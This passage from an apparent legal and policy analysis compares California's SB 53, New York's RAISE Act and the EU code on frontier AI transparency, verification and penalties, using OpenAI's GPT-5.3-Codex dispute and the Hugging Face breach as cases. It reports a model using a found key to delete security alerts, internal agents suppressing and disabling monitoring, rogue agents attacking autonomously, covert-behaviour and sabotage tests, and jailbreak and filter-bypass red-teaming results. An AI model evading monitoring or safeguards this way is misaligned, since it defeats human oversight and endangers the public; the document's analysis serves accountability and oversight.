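- Do its statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings?

The question about redactions would close a gap in the present law. A company now decides for itself whether a passage contains a trade secret, and nobody outside routinely compares the published document with the original. A verifier with both versions could see whether the company had blacked out a technical detail or an embarrassing test result.

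Gounardes's bill also deals with several of the objections from 2025. A company and its verifier could not hold a financial stake in each other, and the verifier's payment could not depend on the result. Companies could choose any verifier that met those conditions until the end of 2028, but only ones accredited by DIGIT from 2029. DIGIT would also have to write rules to protect trade secrets, and it could temporarily bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with developers. The company would still choose and pay its own verifier, so part of the conflict of interest would remain.

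| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | S. 10373 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First yearly audit | 2026 | 2030 | 2027 at the earliest |
| The auditor compares the company's conduct with | The bill's safety duties | The company's own protocol | The company's own framework, the redaction rules and its public statements |
| Choice of auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from an accredited list after 2028 |
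| What the public sees | A redacted report | Anonymised information in a yearly state report | A summary published by the verifier |
| What happened to the clause | Newsom vetoed the bill | Legislators removed it before passage | Gounardes introduced it in May 2026 |

As drafted in 2025, two California bills addressed the shortage of auditors without requiring frontier developers to commission audits. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but a developer that obtained it would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. That might create demand for auditors, though it would also reward companies for finding the most lenient certifier. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register for AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them.

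The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. The accord has no legal force, so a company would not break the law merely by failing to appoint one. But if the company falsely claimed that an outside auditor had checked how it manages catastrophic risk, it could violate the ban on materially false statements in SB 53 and, from January 2027, in the RAISE Act.

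## Judging from outside whether the duties were met

None of the three regimes requires a compliance audit, so outsiders mostly have to judge developers by the documents they can obtain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An early dispute over the law followed that pattern. In February 2026 a watchdog group compared OpenAI's published promises with its account of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, and a journalist reported the discrepancy.

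### Who can read each document

| Document | Regime | Who can read it | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with reasons for material changes | California, New York | Anyone | 22757.12(a)–(b); 1421(1)–(2) |
| Transparency report, often part of a system card | California, New York | Anyone | 22757.12(c); 1421(3) |
| List of large developers that have registered | New York | Anyone | 1428(6) |
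| Summaries of the framework and Model Reports | EU | Anyone, if publication is necessary | Measure 10.2 |
| Yearly report on incidents, without names | California, New York | Legislators and the governor; neither law makes it confidential | 22757.13(g); 1422(7) |
| Disclosure statement | New York | DIGIT; public access to the ownership details is unclear | 1428 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York | Cal OES or DIGIT, and officials to whom they may pass them | 22757.12(d); 1422(2) |
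| Critical safety incident reports | California, New York | The same | 22757.13; 1422(3) |
| Full safety framework | EU | AI Office | Measure 1.4 |
| Model Report | EU | AI Office | Measure 7.7 |
| Serious incident reports | EU | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Measure 9.3 |
| Unredacted originals of published documents | California, New York | The developer, which keeps them for five years | 22757.12(f); 1421(5) |
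| Detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | EU | The developer, for at least ten years after release; AI Office on request | Measure 10.1 |

California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so officials can refuse a researcher's request for them. The exemptions do not stop a developer from publishing its own filings, for instance to show that it reported an incident promptly.

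New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. In the New York State Senate text, section 1422(6) exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's clause refers to the correct section. Someone seeking the New York reports could argue that the exemption does not cover them, but the argument would probably fail because section 1422 also requires DIGIT to let developers submit them confidentially.

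Developers publish the public documents required by the two state laws on their own websites, and neither law requires them to keep old versions online. To prove that a company changed its framework, an outsider needs a saved copy of the earlier text. Public web archives help, but their dates prove only that a document was online by a certain day. If an archive first captured a transparency report on 10 February, the company may have published it on the 5th.

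Much of what outsiders know about dangerous events comes from voluntary disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that California's disclosure rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach and that OpenAI revealed its own part in the attack. Someone who read only the documents California requires might never have learned of it.

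### Public summaries in the EU

Signatories of the EU code must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory presumably decides first and the AI Office can disagree. The measure also sets no deadline, so it is hard for an outsider to call a summary late.

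The case for publication is strongest when other companies have to manage part of the risk. If a developer supplies a model to software companies and expects them to block dangerous requests, those companies need to know which requests the developer's own safeguards miss, so a summary would help them reduce the risk. A developer that offers its model only through its own website could argue that giving the full report to the AI Office is enough. Independent researchers might answer that they cannot help assess a risk without information about it.

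The conditional duty to publish summaries has exceptions. A signatory need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with a suitable older one. It also need not publish a summary of its framework if all its models meet that standard.

Europeans may therefore learn more about the largest models from California's law than from the EU code, because anyone can read a report on an American website. A model trained with 4×10^25 operations carries systemic risk under the AI Act but falls below the state threshold, so the public may get nothing if its developer decides that a summary is unnecessary.

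OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as the public summary of its EU framework, says that the company records its assessments in a Model Report, "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under the California law. The two reports are not interchangeable, because they have different readers and California's must be public. OpenAI says it also publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch, so an outsider should look there for the California disclosures.

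### Redactions and omissions

A developer that redacts a document it publishes under California or New York law must describe and justify the redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. A note such as "we have removed two paragraphs on methods of bypassing our filters, for public safety" would probably suffice. Readers could then judge whether the reason was plausible but could not verify it.

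Both laws allow only necessary redactions, so a company may not black out a poor test result just because it is embarrassing. However, outsiders cannot check whether a redaction was necessary, and the company may discard the original after five years, even if an investigator later wants it.

A large developer can avoid most of the redaction rules by writing a short report, because it has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments. Leaving a detail out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to mark the gap, explain it or keep the omitted text.

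OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes its section on cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details unsuitable for publication, such as information that might help attackers. Much like a redaction notice, this description lets readers know that details were withheld. OpenAI could have left it out, since the law does not require a company to mention the longer report behind a summary.

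In the EU, signatories can remove sensitive commercial information from their public summaries, along with anything that would make safeguards less effective if published. Measure 10.2 does not require them to mark or explain these removals. The AI Office receives the full text, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. If researchers accused a company of publishing a misleading summary, the AI Office could compare the summary with the full Model Report but could hardly settle the argument by releasing that report.

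### A checklist for outsiders

An outsider can turn the state duties into a list of checks. Some produce a clear answer and others almost none:

| Check | Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company published a safety framework? | The document on its website | Yes or no |
| Does the framework address all ten required matters? | Its text | Whether each is present; whether the detail is sufficient is a matter of judgement, especially in New York |
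| Does the company review it every year? | A new version, if the review led to changes | Nothing, if the company changed nothing |
| Did it publish and justify material changes within 30 days? | Dated copies of both versions | Often an answer, if someone saved the old version |
| Does the transparency report contain the seven basic items, such as the release date and the supported languages? | Its text | Yes or no |
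| Does a large developer's report contain the four summaries, on risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators and other steps under the framework? | Its text, compared with the framework | Whether they are present, but not whether they are accurate |
| Did the report appear by the day of deployment? | A dated copy, and the date when the first customer gained access | Usually yes or no, except when a company first releases the model to a few organisations |
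| Did the company explain its redactions? | Marked gaps in the text | An answer only for the gaps it marked |
| Has a large developer registered in New York? | DIGIT's list, from 2027 | Yes or no |

A missing document does not prove a breach. The developer may have trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, or its revenue may have been too low for the fuller duties. It may have put the information under an unexpected title. If the model is an update of an older one, the developer may not consider the update a substantial modification. An outsider should rule out these explanations, or ask the developer about them, before alleging a breach.

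Outsiders can also check compliance better if they compare definitions. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A company that relied only on OpenAI's definition would not be committed to assessing a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage, although California requires its framework to cover such an attack.

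The mismatch may have made little difference, because OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities instead of numbers of victims. A model that helps novices make a known pathogen is dangerous by either measure. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, uses California's figures. Even so, a reader with both texts could have found the mismatch in an afternoon, without confidential material.

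### The GPT-5.3-Codex system card

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as reaching the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but took precautions as if it could. OpenAI published the system card with the model, which met California's timing rule. The company does not appear to have disputed that the law covered the model.

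The card also contains all four kinds of risk summary. It describes tests of cyberattack skills and AI research, gives many of the results, and explains the safeguards. Four outside organisations took part:

| Tester | Subject | Result, as OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Cyberattack challenges of up to 1,000 steps | 86 percent success at simulated network attacks, 72 percent at finding and exploiting software flaws, 53 percent at evading detection; no success on longer attacks with several stages |
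| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Sabotage and concealment | 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2; a low but not zero rate of covert behaviour |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards against misuse | After about ten hours of manual work, one message that bypassed the safeguards on about 78 percent of test requests within 200 attempts |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyberattack skills | Continued progress after tens of hours of work, and previously unknown flaws in real software |

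OpenAI's reporting goes well beyond the minimum in section 22757.12(c), which requires only the extent of outside involvement. A developer could have written that four organisations tested the model and left out the British institute's successful attack. OpenAI also reported that, in one exercise, the model found a password-like key in a log, used it to delete security alerts, and then completed its task. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would probably omit such results.

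Some of the figures still need to be read with care. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model, on both network attacks and software flaws. Irregular used different testing software for at least part of that comparison, so the lower scores may not mean the new model was less dangerous. In Apollo's sabotage tests, Apollo told the model to sabotage its task, so the score measures whether the model can do harm when asked and is little evidence of whether it would choose to.

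The card gives less detail about access. It reports that the institute spent ten hours on manual work, but gives no comparable figures for how long Irregular and Apollo had the model. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a reassuring result came from a thorough search.

### The disputed safeguard

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, and does not mention a formal complaint to the state.

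The dispute is about a table in the Preparedness Framework. For each level of ability, one column describes the danger and the next lists the safeguards. When a model reaches High for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires four things:

- security controls that protect the model;
- safeguards against misuse before customers get access;
- safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment";
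- contributions to better cyberdefence.

Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The third item has no further condition, so if read on its own, it applies to every model that reaches High for cybersecurity and is widely used inside OpenAI.

OpenAI relied on the framework's column about dangers, where it had warned that a model able to bypass technical controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI argued that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both abilities. It said the safeguards were unnecessary for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

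OpenAI writes in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and promises to make its meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

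OpenAI's interpretation has some support. The column on dangers explains why the safeguards exist, and it mentions a misaligned model only together with long-range autonomy. A second table in the framework also covers long-range autonomy, and it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has reached High in any tracked area. If a High rating for cybersecurity were enough on its own, the second table might seem redundant.

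The second table is not redundant, however, because it also applies to other dangers. The first table does not require misalignment safeguards for a model that reaches High in biology, but the second adds them if the model can also act autonomously for long periods. Both tables therefore have a purpose under the Midas Project's interpretation, while OpenAI's interpretation requires adding a condition that the safeguards column does not contain.

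AI Lab Watch independently came to nearly the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but with a "probably". The Midas Project's reading seems better, although that "probably" suggests OpenAI did not invent the uncertainty afterwards.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI told Nolan that indirect tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. The model also failed all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI admits in the card that it has no robust test for this ability and relies on substitutes such as TerminalBench. It also writes there that the model's results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the American testers saw the model make progress for tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker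 OpenAI model had led a worldwide ranking for completing tasks autonomously.

According to the card, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but reviewed the records only after the model had acted. The company concedes that reviewing them afterwards would not prevent harm well enough for the formal report on internal safeguards. If the framework required the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI's own account suggests the company lacked at least an important part of them. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how one reads the table, and on whether use inside OpenAI counted as "large-scale".

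A legal case would also depend on which document counted as OpenAI's framework under California law. In February, OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, and Nolan does not report that OpenAI objected to this. A spokesperson said only that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

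OpenAI did not have to do anything more if the note in the system card only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the note added a new condition, it may have been a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days, by 7 March. If the framework changed on the day of release, it would also be unclear whether the earlier wording governed the company's internal use of the model in the preceding weeks.

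The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company writes its own plan, can change it when necessary, and must follow it honestly.

A watchdog would find it harder to accuse OpenAI in this way today, because the Frontier Governance Framework does not link its cybersecurity tiers to particular safeguards.

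### New accusations after the Hugging Face breach

Five months later the two sides returned to the issue. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had apparently worked on their own for days. Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer deny long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were.

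His argument is much stronger here than in February, because on either reading a model with both abilities would need those safeguards before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. The remaining doubt is whether its internal deployment was large-scale. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and an outsider could not tell from the attack alone how widely OpenAI's staff were using the unreleased model for ordinary work.

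Several experts made the more serious claim that the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. Under the framework, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

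Johnston thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the wording on severity was open to dispute. An attack on Hugging Face does not show that a model can find every kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. That doubt affects only the first route. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the strategy was new, and the framework does not define either term precisely.

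OpenAI would need more than a written plan to end the promised halt. The table requires it to stop "until we have specified" safeguards and security standards for a Critical model, which, read literally, would let it resume once it had written those standards down. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Outsiders can ask a company such questions when its framework is published, but SB 53 does not require the company to answer.

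The legal position had also changed. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. On 28 May, between the two statements, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, which helps reconcile them. An outsider alleging a breach therefore has to establish which document was in force at the time and what it promised.

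### Accuracy and omitted tests

Outsiders can check whether a disclosure is present, on time and complete without running any tests. To check whether a reported result is accurate, they have to repeat the test, and often they cannot. One test in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, CVE-Bench, measures whether a model can exploit real flaws in websites and is described in a public paper. Another, Monorepo-Bench, uses OpenAI's private code. A third consists of 20 problems that had delayed the company's own projects, and outsiders don't have the records needed to recreate them.

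Even a public test may produce a different score when someone outside the company runs it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitors conversations, and sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model. A researcher who repeated CVE-Bench through the ordinary product might therefore measure the effect of these safeguards, or even test the wrong model. If the researcher got 40 percent where OpenAI had reported 80, OpenAI's figure could still be correct. A score far above OpenAI's would be stronger evidence against its figure, because safeguards should not make a model better at attacks.

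Outsiders can more easily question the conclusion a company draws from its results. OpenAI's testers spent 3,526 hours looking for ways around one of its main filters. In one exercise, they submitted 21 general methods of bypassing the filter. Six worked on every example and 14 worked on most. In another, they filed 279 reports of missed material, and experts confirmed 132. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards as a whole sufficiently reduced the risk, because attackers would also face account checks and further monitoring.

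A reader may find that too optimistic and has enough figures to explain why. But the testers had used earlier models, and the Safety Advisory Group based its decision on the longer, confidential report. An outsider can therefore show that the published reasons are weak, but can't tell whether the unpublished ones are better.

Omitted tests are even harder to detect. If a framework promises a test of biological weapons skills before every release and the system card does not mention one, readers can see the gap. But if the framework promises only "appropriate evaluations", the company can choose which tests to run, and readers cannot tell which are missing. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires summaries only of assessments conducted under the framework, so a company might also leave out an extra test by treating it as research.

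Selective reporting can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of passing any one safety test by luck. A reader who sees a single pass will find it fairly reassuring. But if the company ran five independent tests and reported only a pass, the chance that it had at least one to report was:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent

The published result would be the same in both cases. A company can remove this doubt by naming its tests in the framework before running them and then reporting every result, including failures. California and New York both allow this, but neither requires it. The EU code requires signatories to give the AI Office all relevant results, so omitting one is a breach, but officials would need other evidence to discover the omission.

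## Penalties, enforcement and challenges to the laws

### What each regime can punish

Section 22757.15 in California and section 1427 in New York penalise the same four failures by a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its safety framework;
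- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own safety framework.

The penalties differ:

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be fined | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
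| Failure to register | No register | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs | No register |
| Who acts | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court; DIGIT on registration, after a hearing | European Commission |

New York's legislature originally set much higher penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that, before the 2026 amendment, a developer could have faced a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

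In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks the Act intentionally or through negligence. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, or that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. In setting the fine, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the provider committed to under a code of practice. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision, and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

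Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that earns most of its income from one model, such an order could cost far more than a fine. Neither state law gives regulators this power.

### How large the fines are

The EU's two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3 percent of that is €15 million. Below that turnover, the fixed limit applies because it is higher, so the maximum fine is a larger share of a smaller company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €90 million could be fined almost 17 percent of it.

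Treating a dollar as equal to a euro, the maximum EU fine for a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion is 600 million. The maximum penalty for one violation in California is 1 million, or 0.005 percent of that turnover. To match the EU figure, California would have to prove 600 violations at the maximum penalty, and New York would have to prove 201.

New York's daily registration penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, but a company that did not register might owe more. The daily penalty is "in addition to any other penalty", and the disclosure statement is arguably a document the law requires the company to transmit. If so, the Attorney General could also seek up to $1 million.

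By a rough calculation, the state fines would do little to deter a company that cared only about money. Suppose a company with a turnover of 20 billion is about to launch a product that will earn 1 billion a year, and running a test promised in its framework would delay the launch by a week and lose it about 19 million in revenue. If the company sees a 10 percent chance that anyone will discover that it skipped the test, the expected fine in California is at most 100,000, and the fine would be at most 1 million even if discovery were certain.

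In the EU, the same 10 percent chance of a fine would outweigh the cost of the delay if the company expected the fine to exceed 190 million, about a third of the maximum. This comparison overstates the cost of waiting, since some customers would still buy a week later. It also assumes that the Commission would impose very large fines, which it has not yet done under this part of the Act.

### Counting violations

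Penalties under the two state laws could accumulate, but neither law specifies how to count violations. If a company promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test before every release and skips it four times, a state's attorney general could claim four violations, with penalties of up to $4 million in California or $10 million in New York. The company would argue that its single decision to stop testing was one violation.

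New York's larger penalty applies to each "subsequent" violation. If that means any violation after the first, the second skipped test would cost up to $3 million. If it means a violation after a court has penalised the company once, skipping all four tests would cost at most $4 million in a first lawsuit.

Most breaches seem unlikely to be counted daily. New York's legislators wrote a daily penalty for registration failures but left it out of section 1427, so a transparency report published 30 days late is probably one breach. A framework that omits three of the ten required matters is probably also one breach, because the law penalises the failure to publish "a compliant document".

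One episode can produce several kinds of violation. A company that skips a test promised in its framework and then claims in its system card to have followed the framework has broken the framework and made a false statement. Concealing a critical safety incident that the test would have prevented would be a third violation.

### Publicity and contracts

Publicity probably deters large developers more than the state fines do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards before any regulator had fined it, though the investigations may have been part of the reason. But publicity depends on someone noticing the violation, and a missing test result may interest only specialists, not the reporters who would cover a dramatic cyberattack.

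Contracts could create consequences for less visible breaches. A bank that buys access to a model may require its supplier to obey all applicable laws and reserve the right to end the contract if the supplier doesn't. If a court then found that a developer had broken SB 53, the developer could lose customers even if the penalty were small. Insurers and investors might ask for similar promises. It is hard to judge how much pressure this puts on developers, because such contracts are mostly private and a customer that depends on a model may not want to leave.

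A lawsuit can also harm a company beyond the penalty, because it can force the company to hand over internal messages and test records that may interest other regulators and people with claims of their own.

### Smaller frontier developers

The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $90 million in revenue that releases a frontier model without a transparency report breaks the law in either state, but neither statute provides a fine for it.

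California may instead be able to use its Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices", as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice, so the state could ask a court to order publication and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A small developer would reply that legislators deliberately spared it from penalties. The state has the better argument, at least for a court order, because section 5 of SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law".

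Section 1424 of the RAISE Act also preserves other remedies. Under the state's Executive Law, New York's Attorney General can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law, but a single missing report might not qualify. In the EU, a small provider of a systemic-risk model faces the same €15 million maximum fine as any other company with annual worldwide turnover below €500 million.

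### False and misleading statements

California's section 22757.12(e) and New York's section 1421(4) forbid all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

The ban extends beyond official documents and would cover statements in a chief executive's interview, a blog post or a sales presentation. It does not cover a false claim about how well a model writes software, unless the claim also concerns catastrophic risk.

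A statement can be misleading even if every word is true. A developer might write that outside experts had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, without mentioning that they had only two days and tested an earlier version. A reader would probably infer that the experts had found the released model safe. The Attorney General would also have to show that the difference between this impression and the facts was material, a term that neither law defines.

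The exception has two conditions, and the developer needs both: it must have made the statement in good faith, and the statement must have been reasonable in the circumstances. Three invented cases show the difference:

| Statement | Good faith | Reasonable | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer reports that its model cannot design a new pathogen, after thorough tests that later prove wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
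| A manager sincerely makes the same claim without checking whether anyone has run the tests | Yes | No | No |
| A manager makes the claim after staff have warned that the tests were invalid | No | No | No |

The exception protects companies that are open about uncertain science. Without it, they would have a reason to publish as little as possible. It also makes internal records decisive. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. If OpenAI had misread its own framework, the exception would still protect it as long as its belief was reasonable and sincere. That would be much harder to argue if its own lawyers had warned against that reading in an email.

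If a developer sincerely promises never to release a certain kind of model and breaks that promise a year later, the promise was not a false statement when the developer made it. If the promise was in the framework, the duty to follow the framework may cover the change.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal breaches that no published document shows, such as a test the company promised but never ran. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code to protect some of these employees. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, a frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against a "covered employee" or use a contract to silence one.

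A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's disclosure rules. The employee does not have to show any danger under the second ground, so a report about a missing internal-use summary would qualify.

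The law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list journalists, so an employee who gave a newspaper the evidence first could not rely on this section.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. They must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and inform officers and directors every quarter, except those the employee has accused.

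An employee who sues the developer only has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other retaliation. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable legal fees.

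The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections is their narrow definition of a covered employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that limited who was eligible. A software engineer outside the safety team might be the first to notice that a model had disabled its own monitoring, but not be covered.

"Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report suspected violations of law. The engineer could therefore tell the Attorney General about a missing transparency report. Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, and that gap matters because these laws leave so many safety decisions to the developer.

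Morrison Foerster notes that the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, the state's general whistleblower law, still protects employees who report illegal conduct or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It covers employees in any role and individual contractors, so it is in some respects wider than SB 53's new sections, but it does not require developers to set up an anonymous channel. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

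From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about disclosures from covered employees. The report may give the first evidence of whether anyone uses the new whistleblower protection.

### California's case against OpenAI

California has taken the most visible action so far, but mainly under older laws. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. His office then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents. The office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

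California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. But two of the complaint's central allegations, that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards, resemble SB 53's rules.

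SB 53 allows only monetary penalties. Under older laws, the state is also asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests models, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control and penalised both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement, which could produce a far larger sum.

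OpenAI objected that the suit appeared to single it out but promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The same report describes an episode that fits SB 53's reporting requirement better than the Hugging Face breach does. According to the state, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations designed to provoke deception would not apply, because the agents were in internal use. The incident would be reportable if the agents actually deceived OpenAI in this way and, by doing so, showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public does not know whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES.

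The investigation also shows how hard it is to obtain information after an incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office says unanswered questions have left the scope of the problem unclear (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). These are one side's claims, and a company under investigation has legitimate reasons to dispute how much it must hand over.

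A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the breach in a California court on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The nonprofit cannot collect SB 53's penalties, because only the Attorney General may seek them. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, in what Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI* describes as the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents.

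The breach has also increased support for a stricter law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener called the narrower law's failure to cover the breach a mistake. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, Newsom has since signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

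### The Commission's questions and New York's rules

If the European Commission made its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic formally under Article 91, it could fine either company for an incomplete or misleading answer. A company that replied as California alleges OpenAI did would take a much greater risk under EU law than under California law.

The date of the breach may limit any EU fine. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the AI Act's duties already applied, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued into August, such as inadequate security for further tests.

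In New York, the RAISE Act's requirements have not yet taken effect, and DIGIT is still hiring. A small office could keep a register and read a few incident reports, but it would have more trouble checking whether a technical summary left out something important.

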